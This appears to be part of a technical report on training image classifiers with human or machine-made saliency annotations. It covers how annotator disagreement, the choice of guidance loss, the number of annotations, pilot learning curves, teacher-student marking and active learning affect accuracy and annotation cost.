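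Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the experts share. If all five experts learned to look for the same misleading sign, the average map would have a value of 1 in the wrong place, and adding five more with the same training would not change it. Kappa and IoU would both be high. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about labels, where agreement measures miss a misunderstanding that every annotator shares. Detecting such a bias requires outside evidence, such as a biopsy, or annotators who trained elsewhere.

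A test by Boyd and colleagues suggests how much worse consistent error can be. They trained DenseNet on chest X-rays, replacing the radiologists' gaze with deliberately bad guidance.

| Guidance | AUC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.734 |
| Radiologists' gaze | 0.762 |
| Random noise | 0.699 |
| Inverted gaze maps | 0.444 |

The inverted maps directed the network to the places where radiologists had not looked, and it then performed worse than guessing. No real group of experts would be so consistently wrong, so the test shows that annotation errors can hurt performance, but not how much they are likely to in practice.

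Some reasons for a label can't be marked on an image. A scan may look normal because nothing in it is wrong, and the REFLACX radiologists found nothing to report in 22.8% of the main set, so those scans have no ellipses. If a buyer treats the missing marks as a map of zeros, the CYBORG loss penalises the network for using any part of the image. Switching off the map term for these scans would avoid this. Extra annotators don't help here, but another form of annotation might, such as the level of certainty, from under 10% to over 90%, that the REFLACX radiologists attached to each ellipse.

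### Whether the expert's ability limits the model

Coglianese and Crum suggest that the expert's ability may come to limit how well a guided model performs. Experts mark only the evidence they can recognise, and the guidance loss penalises the model for using anything else, including evidence that could help it outperform the expert.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, prove a result that supports part of this argument. They compare the best possible predictor that uses all the relevant features with the best one that uses only some of them. On data like the training data, the expected squared errors satisfy

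E[(y − prediction from all relevant features)²] ≤ E[(y − prediction from some of them)²]

The inequality holds because a predictor with all the features doesn't have to use the extra ones. It is strict if a missing feature carries further information about the answer y.

However, the proof concerns a predictor that cannot use the missing features, whereas the guidance loss only makes them costly to use. Suppose one network uses unmarked evidence and gives the correct class a probability p, while another follows the mark exactly and gives it q. If D is the mismatch between the first network's map and the mark, that network has the lower loss when

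log(p / q) > D · (1 − α) / α

In the four-cell example, p is 0.8 and D is 2 if it is the sum of the squared differences, or 0.5 if it is their average. The table shows how low q must be before using the unmarked evidence helps.

| α | q must be below (summed) | q must be below (averaged) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.73 |

With α = 0.85, a moderate gain in confidence is enough to justify departing from the mark. With α = 0.25 and summed differences, the mark must almost always be followed.

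The limit may be tighter in practice than the formula suggests, because guided networks, like other networks, can quickly learn to classify almost every training image correctly. When both p and q are close to 1, the left side of the inequality is close to zero, so the label term does almost nothing to push the network away from the marks. The network is then unlikely to keep using unmarked evidence that would help only on new data.

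The iris study suggests that a model guided by people without special training can still do better than they do. Boyd and colleagues report that the annotators mistook 43.7% of genuine irises for abnormal ones and missed about 35% of textured contact lenses. The guided model had an error of 16.37% on a competition test set, compared with 29.78% for the competition's winner. The annotators judged different images from the model, so their results aren't directly comparable.

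The annotators and the guided models scored closer to each other on faces. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake is ranked above a randomly chosen real face, so the annotators' 69.2% accuracy at picking the fake from a pair corresponds to an AUC of 0.692. In Boyd and colleagues' later study, the best guided versions of three networks had AUCs of 0.675, 0.704 and 0.714, mostly on faces from generators whose images the annotators never saw.

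Both studies used correct labels from an outside source to discard the marks that accompanied wrong answers, so the models learned from better annotations than a typical annotator could have produced. A hospital whose radiologists supply both the labels and the marks can't filter out errors this way, so the argument that annotators' accuracy limits the model's is much stronger there. Beating untrained volunteers also doesn't show that a guided model can beat specialists.

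### Combining several annotators

Suppose four of five annotators mark the first cell and the fifth marks the second.

| Method | Resulting map | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Union | (1, 1, 0, 0) | How many people marked each cell |
| Average | (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) | Which marks came from the same person |
| Separate maps | Four of (1, 0, 0, 0), one of (0, 1, 0, 0) | No information, but training needs a rule for using them |

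A union of experts' marks keeps what only one expert noticed, but it also keeps careless marks. If each of five people independently has a 10% chance of wrongly marking a cell, the union will include that cell 41% of the time. A union therefore suits a few careful specialists better than a crowd.

Boyd and colleagues averaged the annotators' maps in all three of their tasks. They argue that low agreement doesn't make a map poor, since annotators may have found different features useful. The average keeps those features at a reduced weight. However, if half the annotators rely on the eyes and half on the ears, the average gives weight to both, which matches no annotator's reasoning.

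Keeping the annotators' maps separate solves this only if the loss changes too. With squared differences, the average penalty over the separate maps equals the penalty against the average map plus the spread among the annotators. The spread doesn't depend on the model, so training on the separate maps is equivalent to training on their average, unless someone rescales the average map. The loss could instead penalise only the distance to the nearest annotator's map. The model could then rely fully on the eyes or fully on the ears, but it could also follow an annotator who was wrong. Storing the separate maps makes sense in any case, because a buyer can later compute a union or an average from them but cannot recover them from either.

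### Gaze, drawn marks and non-experts

Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues compared each radiologist's gaze with the ellipses the same person drew afterwards, using a correlation that is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Gaze on the X-ray in question scored 0.380, while a map of where radiologists look on average scored 0.326, so most of the match came from general habits of looking rather than the specific image. Gaze was most likely to be on an abnormality about 2.5 seconds before the radiologist mentioned it, and this timing could help extract more from the gaze data. The comparison doesn't show which maps would train a better model.

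Marks from non-experts can be useful, since the face and iris studies used only those. Boyd and colleagues note that there are no formally trained iris examiners. Guidance raised AUC much more on faces, which untrained annotators marked, than on X-rays, which radiologists marked, but the tasks differ too much for this comparison to show the effect of expertise. *Performance of Human Annotators in Object Detection and Segmentation* (2024) cites research on aerial and satellite images of cities, where marking object boundaries and ambiguous areas accurately often required experts.

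A buyer can compare expert and non-expert annotations by having two experts and several non-experts mark the same pilot set of images. If the non-experts' marks overlap with each expert's about as well as the experts' marks overlap with each other, paying experts to mark the rest may add little. The comparison should use maps shrunk to the guidance loss's grid, since differences in fine outlines disappear at that resolution.

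## Estimating how many annotations are needed

Most of the cost of an annotation project is proportional to N, the number of usable annotated images, so a buyer has to estimate N before setting a budget. Published projects give little guidance because their annotation counts differ by a factor of more than 20,000. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes collecting about 570,000 written explanations for a dataset of sentence pairs. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (Rao, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) reports that boxes on only 25 photographs substantially changed an image classifier's saliency maps.

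### Why no general number exists

Some shortcuts take far fewer marks to remove than others. If every scan from one hospital has the same printed marker in a corner, every mark that leaves out the corner gives the network the same correction, and a few dozen marks may be enough. If the real evidence is a faint shadow that can appear anywhere in the lung, a mark on one scan gives little information about the next. There is also more to correct when the shortcut is strong. When Tao and Shokri planted misleading features in their training sets, their guided models did best on all three tasks at every training-set size they tried.

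The form of annotation also matters, because not every annotation applies to a single image. In *Clarify* (2024), non-experts look at a model's errors after a first round of training and describe in ordinary language the misleading pattern behind them. One such sentence can apply to thousands of images, so comparing it with a number of boxes makes little sense.

The number of annotations needed also depends heavily on what the network learned before the project began. If it already has good features for beaks and wings, the annotations only need to teach it which ones to use, while an untrained network has to learn the features as well. The number also depends on the project's goal, which might be a convincing saliency map, higher accuracy on familiar images or higher accuracy after a distribution shift.

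### What the theory bounds

*Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem mathematically. It treats an annotation as a constraint on the model's explanation, for example that the output should barely change when the background pixels change. Each model has a score on each example for how badly it violates the constraint, where 0 means that it complies. Training selects the model with the fewest errors on n labelled examples, out of those whose average violation on k annotated examples is at most τ.

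Their main theorem limits the error of the selected model on new examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error ≤ error(h*) + 2R_n(H) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

Here h* is the most accurate model whose true average violation is at most τ − ε, and H is the set of models whose true average violation is at most τ + ε. R_n is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can fit random labels on n examples. The margin ε allows for the difference between the violation on the annotated examples and the violation in general:

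ε = 2R_k(G) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2k)

G contains the violation measures of all the models under consideration.

According to the theorem, marks can reduce the number of labels needed by ruling out models with the wrong explanations. The remaining models have less capacity to fit noise in the labels. But a constraint that is too strict or wrong may also rule out the accurate models, which raises error(h*).

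Pukdee and colleagues calculate the reduction for linear models on data spread evenly over a sphere. Without marks, the complexity is at most B/√n, where n is the number of labels and B is a limit on the size of the weights. If marks keep the weights within an angle τ of a given direction, this bound is multiplied by about sin τ when there are many features. An angle of 30 degrees halves the bound, which has the same effect as four times as many labels because the bound falls with the square root of n. In this idealised case, and if the given direction is correct, the marks would allow roughly a 4-fold cut in labels, within the 3- to 10-fold range that Tao and Shokri reported.

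However, practitioners can't use the theorem to calculate N. Its complexity terms depend on the model, and Pukdee and colleagues work them out only for linear models and two-layer networks, which are much shallower than image classifiers.

The bound is also very loose. The second term of ε depends only on k and δ. With δ = 0.05, it is 0.30 for 25 annotations and 0.047 for 1,000, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible violation. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 21,900 annotations for any task. The number actually needed can be far smaller. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one exact annotation determines the direction of its weights, but the first term of ε still allows an error of 36 degrees after 25 annotations.

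Small changes in the model can greatly change how many annotations are needed. For a two-layer network with m hidden units, Pukdee and colleagues guarantee full recovery of the weights only with a number of exact annotations that grows at least as fast as 2^m, which is more than 1,000 for ten hidden units.

The theorem also assumes that the labelled, annotated and future examples all come from the same distribution. This excludes distribution shift, the main reason for buying annotations. The benefit of annotations fades as labels accumulate when there is no shift, because enough labels will identify the best model on their own, but it may not fade when there is one. For example, if every landbird in the training set is standing on land, a million more such photographs won't teach a network to separate the bird from the background. Because the theorem assumes that the annotated examples are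 a random sample, it also doesn't cover active learning, in which the buyer chooses which images to annotate.

Annotations can improve a model's explanations on new images only if they follow a pattern. Pukdee and colleagues point out that if the correct regions in different images are unrelated, a model can't learn where the evidence lies in a new image, however many annotations it gets. A simple pattern, such as "ignore the background", takes fewer annotations to learn than a complicated one.

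The number of annotations needed also depends on the training method. In a synthetic test, Pukdee and colleagues varied the number of annotated examples and compared two ways of using them. Adding a penalty to the loss, as CYBORG does, beat training on labels alone only when there were enough annotated examples. The other method, which alternated between fitting the labels and correcting the explanations and also used unlabelled data, beat training on labels alone at every number they tried.

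### Guidance from 25 annotated photographs

Rao and colleagues ran the broadest practical comparison, using two standard collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. The model has to name every kind of object in a photograph, and there may be several. The researchers took networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, trained them on the VOC or COCO labels, and then trained them further with bounding boxes and a guidance loss.

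They compared four guidance losses. The table shows how these differ by giving their values for three possible model saliency maps of an image with four cells. The annotator's box covers the first two cells, but the object fills only the first, and the second contains background.

| Guidance loss | How it is calculated | Mostly the object (1, 0.1, 0, 0) | Fills the box (1, 1, 0, 0) | Goes outside the box (1, 1, 1, 0) |
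|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Average difference between box and map | 0.23 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | Average of −log(map) inside the box | 1.15 | 0 | 0 |
| RRR* | Sum of squared map values outside the box | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Energy | Minus the share of positive map values inside the box | −1 | −1 | −0.67 |

The L1 and cross-entropy losses are both lower for the map that fills the box than for the one that concentrates on the object. Cross-entropy doesn't penalise the use of background outside the box. The Energy loss, which Rao and colleagues proposed, is equal for the first two maps and penalises only the third.

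This difference affects how carefully annotators have to work. Rao and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% during training and compared the resulting maps with the original boxes. With the enlarged boxes, the Energy loss gave almost the same results, while the L1 loss gave markedly worse ones. Annotators can probably draw quick, loose boxes for training with the Energy loss, although this experiment did not measure the accuracy of predictions on unfamiliar images.

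The researchers drew boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 photographs). They used a B-cos network, a design whose saliency maps follow directly from its own calculations. The share of positive map values inside the boxes rose by up to 23.0 percentage points, while the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of objects it finds, fell by 0.3 points. IoU, another measure of how well the maps match the boxes, rose by at most 1.4 points, and F1 fell by 2.5 points in that case. Boxes on 10% of the images improved the maps nearly as much as boxes on all of them.

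The 23-point gain is the best result from a search. Rao and colleagues trained each version with three weights for the guidance loss, evaluated the model at every saved stage of training, and kept every result that no other result beat on all measures. A team that trains only one model should expect a smaller gain. When training with few boxes, Rao and colleagues also raised the weight of the Energy loss 100-fold to keep it in proportion to the label loss. A team that used fewer annotations but left this weight unchanged might wrongly conclude that a small set doesn't work.

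Even with boxes on every image, improving the maps usually lowered F1, although a few versions improved both measures. Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity between the training and test photographs. If people often appear next to bicycles in both sets, a person is useful evidence for a bicycle, and a network that stops using that evidence loses information.

### A test where the background misleads

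Guidance should be more useful when the background stops predicting the answer. Rao and colleagues tested this with Waterbirds-100, an artificial dataset in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water. In the test set, each type of bird is equally likely to appear on either. They used boxes for a random 1% of the training images and averaged four runs, one for each combination of two random seeds and two sets of annotated images. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after guidance with the Energy loss.

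| Network and guided layer | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | All test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input layer | 37.2 → 40.4 | 43.4 → 56.1 | 68.7 → 71.2 |
| Conventional, input layer | 39.6 → 42.4 | 53.7 → 47.9 | 70.8 → 71.2 |
| Conventional, final layer | 39.6 → 56.1 | 53.7 → 60.7 | 70.8 → 78.1 |

In their main results, Rao and colleagues report the first network's accuracy on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group. Guidance raised this accuracy by 12.7 points. But the same network did worse on landbirds on water, both before and after guidance. Its accuracy there rose by only 3.2 points, to 40.4%, which is still worse than guessing between two classes.

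With the conventional network, the effect of the same annotation budget depended heavily on which layer was guided. Guidance at the final layer raised accuracy on landbirds on water by 16.5 points, although results varied by about 7 points between runs. Guidance at the input layer lowered accuracy on waterbirds on land by 5.8 points. If a small set of annotations has no effect, it therefore makes sense to try another layer before paying for more annotations. Rao and colleagues did not test larger sets on Waterbirds-100, so it is unclear how much additional boxes would have improved accuracy.

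### A few dozen annotated birds

*Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (Ramachandram, 2026) measured how results change with widely varying amounts of annotation. The task was to identify 200 bird species in about 11,800 photographs. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named attributes, such as throat colour, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone. Ramachandram's version computes a separate attention map for each of 12 body parts. A prediction about wing colour can use only the features that the wing map selects, but without guidance the wing map may select another part of the image.

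The annotations were keypoints, single points that locate the beak, wing and other parts. An additional loss moved the centre of each attention map towards the matching keypoint. Pointing accuracy is the share of cases in which the map's strongest point fell within one cell of the keypoint on a 32 × 32 grid. The table gives averages over three seeds.

| Images with keypoints | Pointing accuracy (%) | Species accuracy (%) |
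|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 86.4 |
| 27 | 52.8 | 88.5 |
| 54 | 60.1 | 88.7 |
| 269 | 65.6 | 88.8 |
| 539 | 67.0 | 88.8 |
| 1,348 | 68.6 | 88.8 |
| 2,697 | 69.6 | 88.8 |
| 5,394 | 70.4 | 88.9 |

With keypoints on 27 images, 0.5% of the training set, the model reached three-quarters of the pointing accuracy it achieved with keypoints on every image. According to Ramachandram's abstract, species accuracy stayed within a point of a fully supervised baseline even with no keypoints. But the table shows a 2.5-point difference in species accuracy between using no keypoints and using keypoints on every image. Most of that difference came from the first 27 images, and species accuracy was flat after that.

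But the figure of 27 leaves out most of the human input. Every training image also had labels for up to 312 attributes, about 1.7 million labels in total. The image features came from DINOv3, a large pretrained model that Ramachandram kept frozen. A hospital with no attribute labels and an ordinary pretrained network should not expect the same result from 27 scans.

The model's design also made a large difference. Ramachandram's reference version had whole-bird boxes and keypoints for every training image, but its pointing accuracy was only 36.4%. The better design exceeded that with 27 annotated images, so the change in design more than made up for having thousands fewer annotations.

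### Moving the map and improving the predictions

The number of annotations needed depends on whether the goal is to move a saliency map or to improve predictions. In the bird study, increasing the number of images with keypoints from 27 to 5,394 raised pointing accuracy by 17.6 points but species accuracy by only 0.4 points. At $2 an image, the extra annotations would cost about $10,700. A buyer who needs explanations that users can check might pay for at least some of them, but one interested only in species accuracy on similar photographs would stop at 27 images.

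Guidance changes the maps more easily than the predictions because the guidance loss acts on the maps directly. Predictions improve only if the network stops relying on evidence that is misleading on the test images and starts relying on better evidence. On the VOC photographs, the old evidence was still useful, so 25 boxes greatly improved the maps without improving F1. A small number of boxes raised overall accuracy on Waterbirds-100, where the old evidence was misleading. Ramachandram's test photographs came from the same collection as the training set, so that experiment can't show whether better maps would help on unfamiliar images.

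### Running a pilot

A pilot lets the buyer draw a learning curve for the actual task, plotting error against the number of annotations. For example, the buyer might have experts annotate 400 randomly chosen training images, then shuffle the annotated images. The first 25 form the smallest set, the first 100 the next, and all 400 the largest. Because each larger set contains the smaller ones, the buyer pays for 400 annotations instead of 525, and the sizes are easier to compare.

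The experiment should use the same labelled training images throughout and vary only the number of annotations. Training with no annotations provides the baseline and is the first of several control conditions that a fair test needs. The weight of the guidance loss should be retuned for each number of annotations, given how much Rao and colleagues had to change it.

About ten training runs at each size, each with a different random seed and a different ordering of the pool, give a reasonable first estimate. Ramachandram used three seeds, while Pukdee and colleagues used 40 for their experiments on text. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the standard error is 2.3 points for an average of three runs and 1.3 points for an average of ten. The spread between runs will look too small at the largest size, because every ordering of a 400-image pool contains the same 400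 images, so the spread reflects randomness in training but not in which images entered the pool.

The test set should contain the kind of shift the buyer expects, such as scans from another hospital or faces from a newer generator. It should also be large enough to measure the error rate precisely. An error rate of 25% has a standard error of about 2.2 points when measured on 400 images and about 0.9 points on 2,500. Extra training runs don't reduce this standard error. The budget should also include marks on some of the test images, which are needed to measure map agreement.

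Researchers should not use the shifted test set to choose the guidance weight or decide when to stop training. The published validation set for Waterbirds-100 had the same mixture of birds and backgrounds as the test set, so using it for these choices would have leaked information about the test set. Rao and colleagues replaced it with one that contained only the combinations found in training.

The buyer should plot map agreement and accuracy as separate curves, and fix a stopping rule before seeing either. The rule should specify the outcome that counts, the value of each point of improvement and the maximum budget. Without it, the buyer may be tempted to switch to the map curve if the accuracy curve is flat, or to choose the annotation set size that scored best by chance.

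### A worked learning curve

Suppose the error on the shifted test set follows the invented curve

error = 0.20 + n^(−0.5)

where n is the number of annotations, each of which costs $2.

| Annotations | Error | Cost of this step | Reduction in error | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40% | $50 | | |
| 100 | 30% | $150 | 10 points | $15 |
| 400 | 25% | $600 | 5 points | $120 |
| 1,600 | 22.5% | $2,400 | 2.5 points | $960 |
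| 6,400 | 21.25% | $9,600 | 1.25 points | $7,680 |

Each step costs four times as much as the one before and achieves half the improvement, so the cost per point rises eightfold. If a buyer values a point at $800, going from 100 to 400 annotations is easily worth it at $120 per point, but going from 400 to 1,600 isn't, because it costs $2,400 for 2.5 points, or $960 per point.

The buyer could still pay for part of that step. At n annotations, the next small improvement costs n^1.5 / 25 dollars per percentage point, which reaches $800 at about 740 annotations. Buying 340 more annotations after the pilot would cost $680 and reduce the error from 25% to about 23.7%.

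No number of annotations reduces the error below 20% on this curve. If the application requires an error of 15%, the buyer has to change something else, such as the form of the marks, the guidance loss or the variety of the training images. An $800 pilot can reveal this before the buyer spends $12,800.

### How extrapolation from a pilot fails

In practice, a buyer doesn't know the formula and has to infer it from a few measurements. Suppose the buyer has measured only an error of 30% with 100 annotations and 25% with 400, and assumes that every 4-fold increase in annotations multiplies the error by the same amount. The resulting curve fits both measurements exactly, but it keeps falling towards zero. It predicts an error of 17.4% at 6,400 annotations, where the true figure is 21.25%. With the pilot's result at 25 annotations, the buyer could have noticed the problem, because the curve predicts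 36% there and the pilot found 40%.

Three results are enough to estimate the floor, but the estimate is very sensitive to noise. The table shows how the estimate changes if the buyer correctly measures the first two errors as 40% and 30% but mismeasures the third, at 400 annotations, by one percentage point.

| Measured error at 400 | Estimated floor | Predicted error at 1,600 | Predicted cost per point |
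|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 15% | 20.4% | $667 |
| 25% (correct) | 20% | 22.5% | $960 |
| 26% | 23.3% | 24.4% | $1,500 |

If the pilot measured 24% by luck, the buyer would pay for the whole step, since $667 is below the limit of $800. A pilot with ten runs and a few hundred test images could easily be off by one point. Repeating the calculation with slightly higher and lower values shows whether an error of that size would change the decision.

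In the bird study, gains in pointing accuracy shrank as more images were annotated. Doubling the annotated images from 27 to 54 raised pointing accuracy by 7.3 points. If each further doubling had added as much, it would have reached about 84% at 539 images. Ramachandram measured 67.0%, and annotating keypoints on every training image gave only 70.4%. Extrapolating from the early gain in species accuracy would have been just as misleading, because species accuracy rose by 2.1 points with the first 27 images and by almost nothing afterwards.

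A pilot can also mislead because the later work differs from it. The experts who annotate the first 400 scans may be more careful than the larger team that annotates the rest, which would make the real curve flatter than the predicted one. If the pilot images all come from one hospital, a hundred images from elsewhere might help more than another thousand from the same place. The curve also applies only to the shift in the test set, and a new scanner or image generator could change both its slope and its floor.

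For these reasons, a buyer should extrapolate only one batch ahead. After buying that batch, the buyer can measure the error again and reapply the stopping rule, so a bad prediction wastes at most the price of one batch.

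## Making a small set of annotations go further

If a pilot curve shows that more marks would help but the budget for expert time has run out, a buyer can try having software make the rest. A model can learn to imitate the marks already collected. Active learning can pick out the images most worth an expert's time. A vision-language model, which is trained on pictures together with text, can turn a written description into marks. Developers of language models similarly use feedback written by AI. Each method still leaves some work for people, including checking the quality of the machine-made marks.

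### Training a teacher model on human marks

Crum and colleagues tested a teacher–student method on synthetic faces and fake irises. It has four steps:

1. Train ten networks on the human-marked images, using the CYBORG loss with α = 0.5.
2. Keep the network with the highest AUC on a validation set. This is the teacher.
3. Run the teacher on further images that have labels but no marks, and save its saliency map for each one.
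4. Train new networks, the students, on those images with the CYBORG loss, using the teacher's maps in place of human ones.

The maps in step 3 were either CAMs or RISE maps. RISE hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. The face teachers learned from the 1,821 images that crowd workers had marked, and the students trained on about six times as many. The extra faces already had labels, but in most other projects someone would have to label every image the student trains on.

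The table gives the average AUC of ten networks on the test faces.

| Network | Small set, human marks | Large set, no marks | Student, teacher of the same design, α = 0.5 | Student, best teacher, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 0.633 | 0.629 | 0.696 | 0.767 |
| ResNet | 0.612 | 0.555 | 0.634 | 0.718 |
| Xception | 0.730 | 0.586 | 0.722 | 0.743 |
| Inception | 0.679 | 0.610 | 0.617 | 0.746 |

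The students in the last column beat both baselines with all four networks, and DenseNet gained 0.134 over training on the human marks alone. But the students in the column before it, which used the basic method, had an average AUC of 0.667, against 0.664 for the small marked set, and two of the four did worse than that baseline. Almost all of the average gain over human marks therefore appeared only after Crum and colleagues made two further changes, both of which make the comparison less fair.

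One change was to give every student the same teacher, an Xception network with CAM maps. Crum and colleagues chose it because its students had the highest AUC, 0.722, on the test faces, and then reported the new students' results on the same faces. They chose from eight combinations of network and map type, so the top score may have been partly luck. If eight equally good teachers produced students whose measured AUC varied with a standard deviation of 0.01, the best would look about 0.014 better than it was. The choice also favours a teacher that suits the six generators in the test set. A buyer who wants to detect faces from future generators can't choose a teacher this way, because those faces don't exist yet.

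The other change lowered α from 0.5 to 0.01, which makes the weight on the map 99 times the weight on the label. The networks trained on human marks kept α = 0.5, so some of the gain may come from the heavier guidance rather than the additional images. The small marked set might also have benefited from a lower α. A fair comparison would try the same values of α for both and use validation data to choose the value for each.

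The teacher's measured benefit also depends on the baseline. Someone who trained all four networks on the human marks would have chosen Xception, which had an AUC of 0.730. The best student reached 0.767, so the teacher would have added at most 0.037.

### The iris results

| Network | Marked set, human marks | "Large" set, no marks | Student, teacher trained without marks | Best student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
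| DenseNet | 0.920 | 0.917 | 0.944 | 0.950 |
| ResNet | 0.854 | 0.905 | 0.908 | 0.920 |
| Xception | 0.852 | 0.948 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Inception | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.939 | 0.947 |

On irises, training without marks beat training with them in three of the four networks. It is unclear whether this was because the unmarked baseline had more images. The student set had only 764 images, one fewer than the marked set, because physical fakes are hard to collect and Crum and colleagues wanted equal numbers of live and fake irises. A diagram on their poster appears to show the baseline training on this set alone, but the paper refers to "all available training data", which could mean both sets together, or 1,529 images.

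If the poster is right, the number of images can't explain the result, but their mix might. *VISER* (Dowling, Piland and colleagues, 2026) lists 198 real irises and 567 fake or abnormal ones in the marked collection, while half the irises in the student set were live.

The best Xception student beat the unmarked baseline by only 0.004. With ten runs of each, the standard error of that difference is about 0.003, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

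The fourth column comes from the supplement, where Crum and colleagues report on students whose teacher was trained without human marks. These students scored 0.017 higher on average than the unmarked baseline. Training the teacher on human marks, with each student again following its own teacher, added only another 0.005. Most of the benefit on irises therefore required no annotation. Part of it may come from the teacher's training images, which influence the student through the maps. Human marks mattered more on faces, where students of unmarked teachers averaged 0.633, compared with 0.595 for the unmarked baseline and 0.667 for students of marked teachers.

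The iris marks may have contained little useful information. Dowling and colleagues trained DenseNet with a guidance loss on the same images and hand-drawn marks, each time leaving out one of seven types of fake or abnormal eye and testing on that type. At a threshold that rejects 1% of real irises, the network missed 78% of the unfamiliar fakes without guidance, 79% to 80% with the hand-drawn marks and 67% to 70% with maps from eye tracking. Outlines made by iris-recognition software did no better than the hand-drawn marks.

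The effect varied widely around the average. The best gaze maps cut the miss rate by 36 percentage points for printed irises but raised it by 16 points for printed irises with patterned contact lenses. Boyd, Bowyer and Czajka had reported good results when they used the hand-drawn marks to blur images, so the marks may be useful in another method. Still, it makes sense to check that the human marks help before paying to produce more of them. Dowling and colleagues suggest training models to predict gaze maps but have not yet tested this.

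The supplement also gives a rough idea of how many marked irises a teacher needs. The student's AUC was 0.905 when its DenseNet teacher was trained on 100 marked irises, 0.940 with 382, and 0.950 with the full set. The result with 100 was worse than the unmarked baseline's 0.917, but the results with 100 and 382 each came from a single run and could easily be off by 0.01 or more.

### How a teacher's errors reach its students

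The method failed with the Inception teacher for faces. Students of the same design guided by its RISE maps had an AUC of 0.508, about the same as guessing. Crum and colleagues then used those maps to train DenseNet, ResNet and Xception students, and all three did significantly worse than with maps from their own teachers. Pictures of the maps show that the Inception teacher had not focused on the important parts of the face, which may explain the poor results.

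This teacher had the highest validation AUC of the ten Inception networks, and validation AUC was the only check in the procedure. A network can classify the validation images well by using a shortcut, and its maps will then highlight the shortcut. The student's loss uses such a map in exactly the same way as an expert's annotation.

Lowering α makes a bad map more harmful. In the earlier example of a wrong mark, with α = 0.5, the network that used the real evidence had a loss of 1.11 and the one that followed the mark had 0.46. With α = 0.01, the losses were 1.98 and 0.009, so the label gave almost no protection against the teacher's mistake.

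Annotating more images with the same teacher doesn't help either, because its errors are systematic and don't average out, like a bias that all the experts share. Even ten thousand maps from one teacher add no human judgement beyond the marks it was trained on.

A better teacher doesn't always help. The iris students' results hardly depended on which teacher they had. Inception students reached an AUC of 0.95 with their own teacher and 0.93 with the supposedly best one.

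### Letting active learning choose the images

In active learning, a network trains on a few annotated images and then ranks the rest by how useful an annotation would be. Experts annotate the highest-ranked batch, and the cycle repeats. One common method ranks images by the margin between the probabilities of the two most likely classes, smallest first. An image with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.45 goes to an expert before one with 0.90 and 0.05.

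The margin identifies images whose labels the network is unsure of, which aren't always the images where a mark would help most. If a network is 99% sure that a bird is a landbird because there are trees behind it, the image probably won't be sent to an expert, although a mark could correct the shortcut. A buyer worried about shortcuts should therefore have experts mark some randomly chosen images too.

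In their 2024 study of active learning, Boyd and colleagues combined this selection with machine-made marks in a method called SAL (Saliency in Active Learning). People first label and mark 5% or 10% of the training images. The researchers then train two networks on these images with the CYBORG approach, one with α = 0.9 to classify well and the other with α = 0.1 to produce good maps. The classifying network selects another 5% of the images for annotation, and both networks train again.

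Once people have marked 20% of the images, they supply only labels, and the map network produces the marks. The network keeps training on the growing set, which includes its own earlier maps. This could help it adapt to new images but could also reinforce its mistakes.

The claimed 80% cut in annotation is relative to marking every training image. It applies only to the marks, because people still label every image that the system selects. The saving in total annotation time is

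0.8 · m / (l + m)

where l is the time to label an image and m is the time to mark it. A radiologist who needs 90 seconds for the label and 30 for a quick circle would save 20%. One who spends ten minutes tracing an outline would save about 70%. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure any time savings, because their datasets don't record how long annotation took. The second network also doubles the computing needed for training.

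The tests used five public datasets of birds, flowers, food, skin lesions and everyday objects. The training sets ranged from 1,020 to 6,433 images, so marking 20% means marking about 200 to 1,290 images. All the marks already existed, and the researchers simulated annotation by revealing them in stages.

On test images, the model's saliency maps overlapped the human masks as much with SAL as they did when every training image was marked by people. SAL also beat a version of Crum and colleagues' method in which the teacher stopped learning when the human marks ran out. With human marks on only 5% of the bird and skin lesion images, it did better than training on masks from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose program for outlining objects.

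These results are about maps rather than predictions. Accuracy was similar at every stage with full marking, with SAL and with no marks, so full marking had very little effect on accuracy for SAL to reproduce. The test images came from the same datasets as the training images, so the study doesn't show whether machine-made marks can replace human ones when the data shifts.

SAL worked with all six selection rules that Boyd and colleagues tried, including random selection. The reduction in marks therefore comes mainly from the map network, which a buyer could use without active learning. But the masks cover whole objects or regions, such as a skin lesion. A network can probably learn to outline a bird more easily than to predict which faint shadow a radiologist would circle.

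### Generating marks from words

Vision-language models can produce marks without any human examples from the project. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, ask a language model for features that distinguish each class, such as "long beak" for a bird. Grounded-SAM, a program that finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, then looks for these features in the images. The outlines for each image form a single mask, and further training makes the image network rely more on evidence inside the mask and less on evidence outside it.

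The researchers used 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, to adjust networks already trained on ImageNet. They report better accuracy on five collections of unfamiliar images, including sketches and artworks. The 1,500 training images came with class labels, which determine the features that Grounded-SAM looks for in each one. However, the label term in the loss uses the class that the network predicts, so when that prediction is wrong, training makes the network more confident in the error.

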